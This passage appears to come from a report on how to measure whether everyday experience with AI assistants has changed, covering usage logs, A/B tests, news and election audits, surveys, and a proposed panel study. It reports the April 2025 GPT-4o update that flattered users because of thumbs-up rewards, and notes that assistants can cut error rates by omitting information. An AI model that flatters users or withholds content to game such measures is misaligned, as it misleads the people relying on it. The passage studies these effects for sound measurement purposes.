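The average falls by more than a point even though nobody's results have changed. Changes in the requests probably had the opposite effect, since coursework gave way to personal requests, including simple ones about sports results and the weather.

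The gap between experienced and newer users shrinks to about three points when Anthropic compares people doing the same narrow kind of task, and is about four points after it also adjusts for the model, the country and the purpose. Practice may explain the gap, but it may also exist because people who found Claude useless had probably left before they reached six months.

The series will also be hard to continue. In June 2026, Anthropic replaced its one-week samples with continuous sampling and changed other parts of its method. It had already switched the model that labels conversations from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has found that such switches usually have modest effects, but the rises it is trying to measure are also modest.

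### Experiments on live users

Companies can avoid many of these problems with an A/B test, a randomized experiment inside a product. The company gives the current version (A) to one random group of users and a new version (B) to another, then compares what the groups do over the same days. On average, both groups bring the same requests, habits and standards, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the version.

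Because these tests include so many users, a company can detect improvements far too small for any individual to notice. Suppose each group has a million people and about 10% of them click the thumbs-up button. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than 0.08 percentage points between the groups only about one time in 20.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually long series of such tests at Meta. It describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them to the public between July 2024 and April 2025 and tested each for seven days. Seven of the eight beat the baseline on both the breadth of people's engagement (by up to 8.8%) and its depth (by up to 19.4%).

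Engagement is a poor measure of helpfulness, though it is a reasonable goal for a character that people talk to for fun. Meta's team used whether a person sent another message within ten minutes as one signal in training. But someone who asks about a parking fine may send another message because the answer was confusing. The team also found user behavior data noisy even after heavy filtering, and relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators to improve the models.

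Even a test of whether people like the answers can mislead a company. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon noticed that the model praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. The company later explained publicly that the update had done well in its automated evaluations and that the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at the time and released the update because of the users' positive response.

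OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It thought this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The A/B tests measured how people felt about the answers at the time. Someone told that their plan to quit a secure job is brilliant may click thumbs-up right away, but not learn for months whether the advice was good.

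The satisfaction classifier would probably also have missed the problem, because users thank a chatbot that flatters them. The faulty update was live for only a few days, so it can't explain nine months of improvement in ChatGPT's ratio. A slower shift toward agreeable answers could explain part of it, and the topic with the best ratio, self-expression, is one where people may especially welcome agreement. The published data don't show whether this happened, because OpenAI reports users' reactions without checking whether the answers were correct.

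### Outside audits

Auditors can check assistants' accuracy by asking them a set of questions and having knowledgeable people grade the answers, so the results don't depend on whether an ordinary user would notice a mistake. If the auditors use the public products, they also test the default models, search tools and hidden instructions that people get.

The best-known audits concern news. In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, examined 3,000 answers from assistants including ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Pew Research Center reported that 81% of the answers had a problem and 45% had a significant one. In its own earlier test, published in February 2025, the BBC found significant problems in 51% of answers.

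The fall from 51% to 45% is weak evidence of progress. The later audit covered more countries and languages and used different questions, and any of these changes could move the result by six points. The 45% figure also doesn't apply to everyday answers in general, because news is hard for assistants, as the facts change after a model's training ends, and because the auditors judged the answers by journalists' standards. A reader who wanted the gist of a story might not have minded a poor source.

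Election audits show a clearer change. *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다* (Lee, 2026) describes audits by the American nonprofit States United, which found in 2026 that factual errors had fallen to 0% for both ChatGPT and Google's AI. But ChatGPT left out the list of candidates when answering 88.9% of the questions about candidates for governor.

An assistant can lower its error rate by saying less, since an answer that names no candidates can't name a wrong one. An audit that counted only errors would make the problem look solved. To see whether the product has become more useful, auditors also have to count the answers that are both correct and complete. In a made-up example, an assistant once gave 70 complete and correct answers out of 100, 20 wrong ones and 10 vague ones. If it now gives 30 complete and correct answers and 70 vague ones, its error rate has fallen from 20% to zero, but people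 get what they asked for less than half as often.

Users may not notice an omission, because they don't know what the full answer would have contained. People who use an assistant to check a claim also have little chance of catching its mistakes. Pew found that only 8% of US adults were looking to chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, but 71% of those used them to check whether something they had heard elsewhere was accurate, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to decide on their vote.

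Repeated audits can also become less informative as they gain attention, because a company that knows which topics an outside group tests may write special rules for them. Special rules for election questions would help voters, but they wouldn't mean that answers about mortgages had improved.

### What people report in surveys

In August 2025, about half of Americans who ever got news from chatbots said they at least sometimes came across information they thought was inaccurate, according to Pew Research Center. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that the figure was 57% in August 2026.

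The increase is probably not just chance. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,153 adults in 2025 and slightly more in 2026. About a quarter ever got news from chatbots in 2025 and 35% did in 2026, which gives roughly 1,300 chatbot news users in the first survey and 1,800 in the second. With groups of that size, random sampling would rarely produce a difference of more than about four points, though Pew's statistical adjustments raise that margin somewhat.

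More people may have noticed errors because they asked more questions. The share of adults who got news from chatbots at least sometimes rose from 9% to 15%. Suppose a reader notices an error in 5% of answers. Someone who asks ten questions a month then has a 40% chance of noticing at least one error:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Someone who asks twenty questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. A user who asks more often will report more errors than one who asks less often, even though the assistant is equally accurate for both.

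People may also have become better at recognizing errors, or at least more confident that they can. Plainspoke (2026), a news digest about AI, reports that 29% of chatbot news users in 2026 found it easy to tell what was true, up from 24% the year before, while 36% found it difficult and 34% weren't sure. The survey results could therefore reflect worse answers, more use, or readers who are better at spotting errors, but they do contradict the simple claim that people see steadily fewer mistakes.

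In the same August 2026 survey, opinions of the AI summaries in search results improved slightly. Among people who had seen them, 25% found them extremely or very useful, compared with about one in five a year earlier, and 58% trusted them at least somewhat, up from 53%. As Plainspoke points out, Pew measured opinions, not whether the summaries were correct. Eddy found that the summaries now reach many more people, so the audience also changed. People may simply have grown used to them.

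Satisfaction surveys could be more direct, but the most relevant one has been done only once. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports 388 responses, collected mostly through technology forums in late 2025. Participants rated each assistant they had used from 1 to 5. The ratings for Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek were too similar to tell apart, although the three differ greatly in funding and benchmark performance. That fits the idea that differences in capability hardly show in daily use. But only about 40 to 45 people rated Claude and a similar number rated DeepSeek, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. Nearly 80% of the participants used AI daily, and they were mostly technology workers and students, so they resemble people who notice new models more than people who don't. Their most common complaints were made-up facts and filters that refused requests.

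One result from this survey is a warning for anyone who plans to repeat it. People whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher than people who had come to it from a competitor. If newcomers from competitors went from 10% to 30% of ChatGPT's users, and the gap stayed the same, the average rating would change by:

(0.30 − 0.10) × (−1.34) ≈ −0.27 points

That is larger than the gap of 0.21 between the survey's early and late respondents, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance. A satisfaction score could therefore fall noticeably while the product stayed the same.

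In April 2026, Anthropic began asking Claude users how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own, and it linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their usage records. Close to six in ten expected AI to be able to do a larger share in a year. If Anthropic asks again in 2027, it can compare those expectations with what the respondents then say. The sample excludes people with fewer than five recent sessions, so it will reveal little about casual users.

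### What people would accept to give up AI

Economists sometimes measure the benefit of a free product by asking how much money people would accept to give it up. The answers help them estimate consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. For someone on a free plan, the surplus is the whole value. Chatterji and colleagues note that Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson used choice experiments to estimate the consumer surplus from generative AI at $97 billion or more in the United States in 2024.

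The total is easier to understand per person. By Pew's count, a third of US adults had used a chatbot by 2024, or about 87 million people. Dividing the total among them gives:

$97 billion ÷ (87 million × 12 months) ≈ $93 a month

This figure is rough because some of those people had tried a chatbot only once and others used generative AI without a chatbot. Still, it is several times the price of a $20 subscription, which suggests that many people get a lot out of AI even if they see little change from one model to the next.

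A single estimate can't show whether that value is rising, and a larger total in a later year wouldn't necessarily show it either. Because chatbot use has grown from 33% to 49% of adults, the total would have risen even if each user valued AI exactly as much as before:

$97 billion × 49 ÷ 33 ≈ $144 billion

Only the value per user can show whether experience has improved, and even that average can mislead. The average may fall because casual users join, even as existing users benefit more. It may also rise because people have come to depend on AI, such as a student who no longer feels able to plan an essay alone. The question also concerns the value of having AI at all, not of having a newer model, so a person could demand $93 to give up AI for a month and still not pay an extra dollar to replace last year's assistant with this year's.

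### The measures compared

| Measure | What it captures | Direction of change | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions in ChatGPT logs | Whether people who write again seem pleased | Better: good-to-bad ratio rose from about 3 to over 4 (late 2024 to July 2025) | Misses silent users and errors that nobody noticed |
| Claude's verdicts on its own conversations | Whether the task looks complete in the transcript | Flat or up to 6 points better (November 2025 to February 2026) | Claude judges Claude, and the mix of users changed |
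| Meta's A/B tests of AI characters | How much people engage with a new version | Better in 7 of 8 tests (July 2024 to April 2025) | Rewards answers that please people or keep them talking |
| BBC and EBU news audits | Journalists' judgments of answers | Slightly better: significant problems in 51%, then 45% of answers (2025) | Questions, countries and languages changed |
| States United election audits | Errors and omissions in answers to voters | Errors fell to 0% for ChatGPT and Google's AI, but omissions remain (2026) | Cautious answers lower the error rate |
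| Pew on news from chatbots | How often people notice inaccurate information | Worse: from about half to 57% (2025 to 2026) | More use gives more chances to notice an error |
| Pew on AI search summaries | How useful and trustworthy people find them | Slightly better: "very useful" or more from about 20% to 25% (2025 to 2026) | Opinions may differ from accuracy |
| Satisfaction survey by Awan and colleagues | Ratings of seven assistants | No trend from one round (late 2025) | Mostly enthusiasts and technology workers |
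| Consumer surplus | The money value of having AI at all | No trend from one estimate (2024) | The total grows with the number of users |

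## How would one design a study to find out whether everyday experience has changed?

In each existing measurement, something besides the product can also change, such as the users, their requests or the judges' standards. A study designed to avoid this would follow the same group of people, called a panel, over time. It would estimate the change between two dates in how well the AI products people in a defined population use meet their own requests.

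Researchers have to settle several details of that definition in advance. The population might be all adults in one country who used a general assistant in the past month. An answer might count as acceptable if the person would use it with only small changes. The researchers also have to decide whether each request or each person counts equally. Counting people equally gives:

experience at one date = average, over people, of (acceptable answers ÷ requests sampled)

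With this choice, someone who sends 500 requests a month doesn't outweigh 100 people who send five each.

### Recruiting a panel and keeping it

Open websites attract enthusiasts, so researchers need to recruit participants by quota. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. They balanced the sample by age, ethnicity and politics and weighted the results to match the census. A model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity.

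The panel also needs quotas for subscription plan and frequency of use. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee et al., 2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people, of whom 30% had a Plus subscription, compared with about 5% of all users, and only four were 65 or older. The study required at least 100 conversations per person, which suited its questions but excluded casual users. Surveys like Pew's could supply realistic targets.

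Many panel members will drop out. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) describes a study with 2,884 eligible participants, all regular ChatGPT users with experience of Prolific. Of these, 767 finished and donated their histories, and 425 of the 767 took part in a follow-up, which is 15% of the original group. At that rate, a panel that needs 1,000 members at the second date must start with about 6,800 eligible people.

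People who stay in the panel may differ from those who leave. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), users of the chatbot service Character.AI were more likely to donate their chats if they had used it for longer or disclosed more about themselves, and less likely if they had higher well-being. The researchers estimated each person's probability of donating and used it to adjust the results. This adjustment depends on assumptions about why people decline, so the panel's organizers should also ask everyone who leaves whether they still use AI and, if not, why.

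New members should join at each date to replace people who left and to show whether practice at judging has made long-standing members harsher.

### Collecting requests and answers

Panel members would export their chat histories, and software on their computers would draw a dozen requests at random from the past month. Members could remove anything private before the sample left their computers, as the Character.AI users could. The researchers should record how many requests members remove and on what topics, because if members withhold their health questions, the sample can't be used to tell whether health answers have improved.

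Karnam and colleagues preferred donated histories to a specially built chatbot because people may behave differently when they know that researchers are recording them. A panel loses part of this advantage after the first collection, since members know the researchers will return. Choosing the month at random and announcing it only afterwards would preserve some of it.

The history also contains the answer the person received on their own plan, and ChatGPT's export names the model that wrote it. Sending the same requests through the companies' programming interfaces (APIs) would be easier, but the results would be different. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini identical test questions through both the APIs and the chatbot interfaces. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher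 through the API. For GPT-5.4 Thinking the gap was 4.6 points, about as large as the difference between two successive versions of the model. Copying the chatbots' hidden instructions and settings did not reliably close the gap.

The gap between API and web results doesn't always go in the same direction. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 and 35.7. The researchers therefore couldn't correct for the gap by subtracting a constant from API results.

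Personal accounts add further variation. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 people enter the same prompts in their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of answers through the API but only 35% of answers in people's accounts.

At the second date, members would paste their old requests into the current product themselves. Each member should rerun only a few, because Wang, Ho and Koyejo had to limit their study to 13 prompts after people dropped out of longer versions. If a member's account has stored last year's conversation about a rental contract, the new product may already have information about how the dispute ended, so members should rerun old requests in a new chat with memory off. A subsample should repeat them with memory on to measure how much it helps.

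The researchers would save each request and answer, along with any attached files, the date, the user's plan, the model and the effort setting. They would also need an unchanging reference model that can answer new requests. One with downloadable weights would work, because they could store it and run it with the same settings every year.

### What members judge

At each date, members would see two answers to each of their requests, one from their product and one from the frozen reference. The answers would appear in random order, in plain text and without names. For each pair, members would say which answer is better (the relative verdict) and whether each is acceptable (the absolute verdict). Chen and colleagues recommend recording both verdicts, because voters in the Chatbot Arena data they studied had to combine the two. Members would also say whether they remember either answer, so the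 researchers can check whether recognition affects the results.

The relative verdicts alone can show that a product has improved, for example if members prefer it to the frozen reference 60% of the time one year and 75% the next, on similar requests. But the verdicts can't show whether people find the product good enough, which is what most complaints are about.

### Four comparisons for four causes

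Suppose members find 80% of their product's answers acceptable in the first year and 81% in the second. A survey that asked only about satisfaction would conclude that almost nothing had changed. But when members judge the first year's saved answers again, they accept only 68% of them. The new answers beat the old ones by 13 points when the same people judge both at the same time:

81 − 68 = 13 points

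Four comparisons show where the hidden gain came from and how much more a better model could add. All the numbers in the table are invented. Members make every judgment in the second year except the original 80%.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Acceptable answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product changed | Old requests: new product's answers against saved answers | 84% against 68% | +16 points |
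| The task mix changed | Frozen reference: its answers to new requests against its answers to old ones | 57% against 60% | −3 points |
| Standards rose | Saved answers: judged now against judged a year ago | 68% against 80% | −12 points |
| Access is limited | New requests: frontier model against the member's own product | 89% against 81% | 8 points |

The first three differences add up to the change that members reported:

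16 − 3 − 12 = +1 point

In this example the product improved a lot, people brought slightly harder requests, and their rising standards hid nearly all of the remaining gain. The access gap is separate because it compares two models on the same date. Measuring it in both years would show whether ordinary plans are falling further behind the frontier. If the gap had been 3 points a year earlier, members would have missed 5 points of the frontier models' improvement.

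Real data won't add up so neatly. Harder requests may lower the frozen reference's score more than a newer product's, which would leave a remainder for the researchers to report. The 13-point gain is also measured by the second year's standard. The first year's more lenient standard might have given a smaller gain, since 80% was already close to the top of the scale. Chen and colleagues suggest publishing a current measure next to the fixed-standard one, because people's needs may really have grown. In this example, the current measure would be 81%.

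The 12-point fall for saved answers may reflect hindsight rather than a higher standard. A member may reject last year's letter to the landlord because they now know that it didn't work. To test for this, the researchers could remove personal details from a few hundred donated requests and have new members judge the same saved answers each year. If those judges also become harsher, hindsight can't be the whole explanation. Some of these answers should contain known errors, which is another suggestion from Chen and colleagues. If people catch more of the errors each year, they have become better at spotting flaws, not just harder to please.

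### How many judgments the study needs

To distinguish a 55% preference for one answer from an even split, the study needs about 783 comparisons in which the member picks a winner. This number comes from the same kind of calculation that shows how many tasks a person needs to notice a change. About 10% of Petrova and colleagues' participants called the overall result a tie, and at that rate the study needs 783 ÷ 0.9 = 870 comparisons in total. Removing the tie button wouldn't help, because people would then pick at random between answers they consider equal.

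The 783 figure gives an 80% chance of detecting the preference. For a 90% chance, Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule of thumb in which δ is the distance from an even split:

n ≈ 2.63 ÷ δ² = 2.63 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,050

Lee stresses that a study that finds no clear preference hasn't shown that two models are equally good, because it may have collected too few judgments. For example, Surge AI's comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 was nearly large enough to detect a 55% preference, but detecting the 53% preference it found would take about 2,200 decisive conversations.

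Verdicts from the same person also tend to resemble each other, so ten from one member give less information than one each from ten members. If the correlation between a person's verdicts is 0.1 (an assumed value), the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 1,650, or 165 members judging ten each. Any group the researchers want to report on separately, such as free users over 55, needs its own 165 members, so a panel of 1,000 could support about six groups.

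Saved answers reduce the number of absolute verdicts the study needs. Reliably detecting a rise from 80% to 81% would take almost 25,000 judged answers at each date. Detecting the difference between 68% and 81% takes fewer than 200 from each set, before adjusting for judges who rate more than one answer.

### Time and outcomes

Someone can like an answer that later turns out to be wrong. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate an AI conversation soon after it ends. It then watches for a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel, and asks whether they would still give the same rating. In a two-week trial with eight people, the extension recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which had a follow-up. When people changed their rating of how far they trusted an answer, they mostly lowered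 it. Eight people are too few to show how common such changes are, but the trial shows that researchers can collect these ratings during ordinary use.

A study could follow a panel of perhaps 200 users and ask them, a week after they get an answer from an AI, whether they used it, how much they changed, and whether it worked. Specialists should also check some of the answers on subjects like tax and medicine, because users may never discover the errors in them.

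People misjudge how much time AI saves them, as the programmers in METR's study did, so this study also needs to time tasks directly. When a member is about to write a letter, software could randomly assign them the current product or the frozen reference and record how long they take to get it ready to send. Members in this part of the study must agree to sometimes use an older model for real work.

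### Old answers and shifting judges

An excellent answer about the best phone under $300 will look poor a year later because it is out of date, and researchers comparing it with a new answer would mistake its age for rising standards. They can label time-sensitive requests at the start and leave them out of the comparisons that use saved answers. They should still report results for those requests separately, because better web search may be one of the main improvements people experience.

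The frozen reference also goes out of date. It may fail on a question about a new tax rule because its training ended before the rule existed, which would make the new requests seem harder than they are. This could account for part of the 3-point drop attributed to the task mix in the example, so this comparison, too, should leave out questions about recent events.

Using AI models as judges would save money and spare members some work, but a judge that changes between dates creates the same problem as rising human standards. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) had 12 models grade 2,377 school essays in Portuguese and English. The severity of the grading shifted between the older and newer model in all five pairs it compared. On a 1,000-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored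 them 125 points higher than its predecessor did. In a study of everyday answers, a shift of 13% of the scale could cancel or double a gain like the one in the example.

One judge became unavailable partway through the audit because its provider restricted access to the old version. Asking a judge to grade the same essay several times made its scores more consistent but not more accurate.

Sunkavalli tested several remedies. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest, 19 points, took about 100. Calibrating the judges against 100 human-scored essays cut their typical error from 191 points to 160, which removed the general bias but left most of the disagreement about individual essays. This evidence comes from essay grading on a single platform, so the shifts may be larger or smaller for everyday requests. The safest plan is to rely on members'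 verdicts for the main result and use AI judges only for extra detail, ideally judges with downloadable weights, which would at least remain available.

### Privacy, cost and who would run it

Removing names does not make a chat history anonymous. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) studies this problem using histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) kept no link between donors and their histories, so donors were told that their histories couldn't be deleted on request. A panel has to keep such a link to connect each person's data across dates. The link makes deletion possible but also makes a leak more harmful. A separate organization could hold the list that connects names to codes.

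Members should also be able to limit what researchers do with their data. A Swiss study, *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), tested a form on which people could choose how much data to donate, for what purpose, and where and how long researchers would store it. The panel would also need permission to run a member's requests on a frontier model, because this may send them to a company the member has never dealt with.

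Paying 1,000 members $75 at each of two dates would cost $150,000. Participants in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) received $75 for about two weeks of recorded chatbot use and a one-hour survey. Member payments would not be the largest cost, because recruiting the thousands of people who later drop out, storing private data securely and paying specialists would add considerably more.

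AI companies already have the records and could run the study most cheaply, but they would be judging their own products, and none of them can see how people use a competitor's product. A university or national statistics office could instead work with a commercial data supplier. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories supplied by Measure Protocol, which people had agreed to share for payment.

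Governments have also begun to collect people's judgments of AI. France runs a public comparison site with a leaderboard updated weekly (*compar:IA*, 2026). Its visitors choose to take part, so the site would need a recruited panel to represent the public, but it shows that a public body can keep such a project going. The researchers should publish their analysis plan before collecting answers, so that nobody can choose the most flattering comparison afterwards.

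### Keeping some users on an old model

A company could learn much of this with a holdout group, a randomly chosen set of users who keep the old product while everyone else moves to the new one. Other online services have done this for years. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes a holdout group that Facebook kept to measure the combined effect of many changes over time, and that outside economists later used for their own research.

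The holdout group could be small. One in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users is 80,000 people, far more than a panel would have. As in a shorter A/B test, users' rising standards affect both groups, so the difference between them shows what the newer model adds. If people with the new model start to bring harder requests and the holdout group doesn't, the better model probably caused the change, which a panel alone couldn't show.

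A long experiment matters here because people take time to adapt. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) examines how Google users' readiness to interact with search ads changes over long periods, which a short test can miss. Users of an assistant may likewise need months to discover what a new model can do. But *SQR* (2018), on LinkedIn's approach to experiments, warns that companies often leave long holdouts running and then stop them without learning anything. It recommends them only for a clear objective, such as measuring a feature that users discover slowly.

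People in a holdout group would also get a worse product, and perhaps a less safe one, so the company should ask for volunteers and then randomly choose which of them keep the old model. Some would try the new model elsewhere, which would shrink the measured difference. Others would stop using the product, and leaving them out of the analysis would make the old model look better than it is. The company would have to keep the old model running and be willing to publish an unflattering result.

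### A fixed monthly audit

Outsiders could run a much simpler study by sending the same 200 everyday requests to the same products every month, using new accounts on the free plan and a popular paid one. Wang, Baumann and colleagues have released software that does this through the chat websites. They asked each question five times and sent at most 150 queries every three hours. At that pace, sending all 200 requests five times would take about 20 hours for each plan. However, the companies' terms of service may forbid automated use, and copying answers by hand is slow, as *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) notes about studies of medical advice.

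A monthly audit would detect sudden changes, such as a new default model, much sooner than a yearly panel. It would be a weaker measure of experience, because its new accounts would have no history and its list of requests would slowly stop resembling what people ask. To keep the list current, the auditors should replace some of the requests each year, running the old and new ones together for a few months so that the results stay comparable. They should also keep the list private. The requests could come from panel members, with their permission, and the audit could then help show when any change the panel finds took place.
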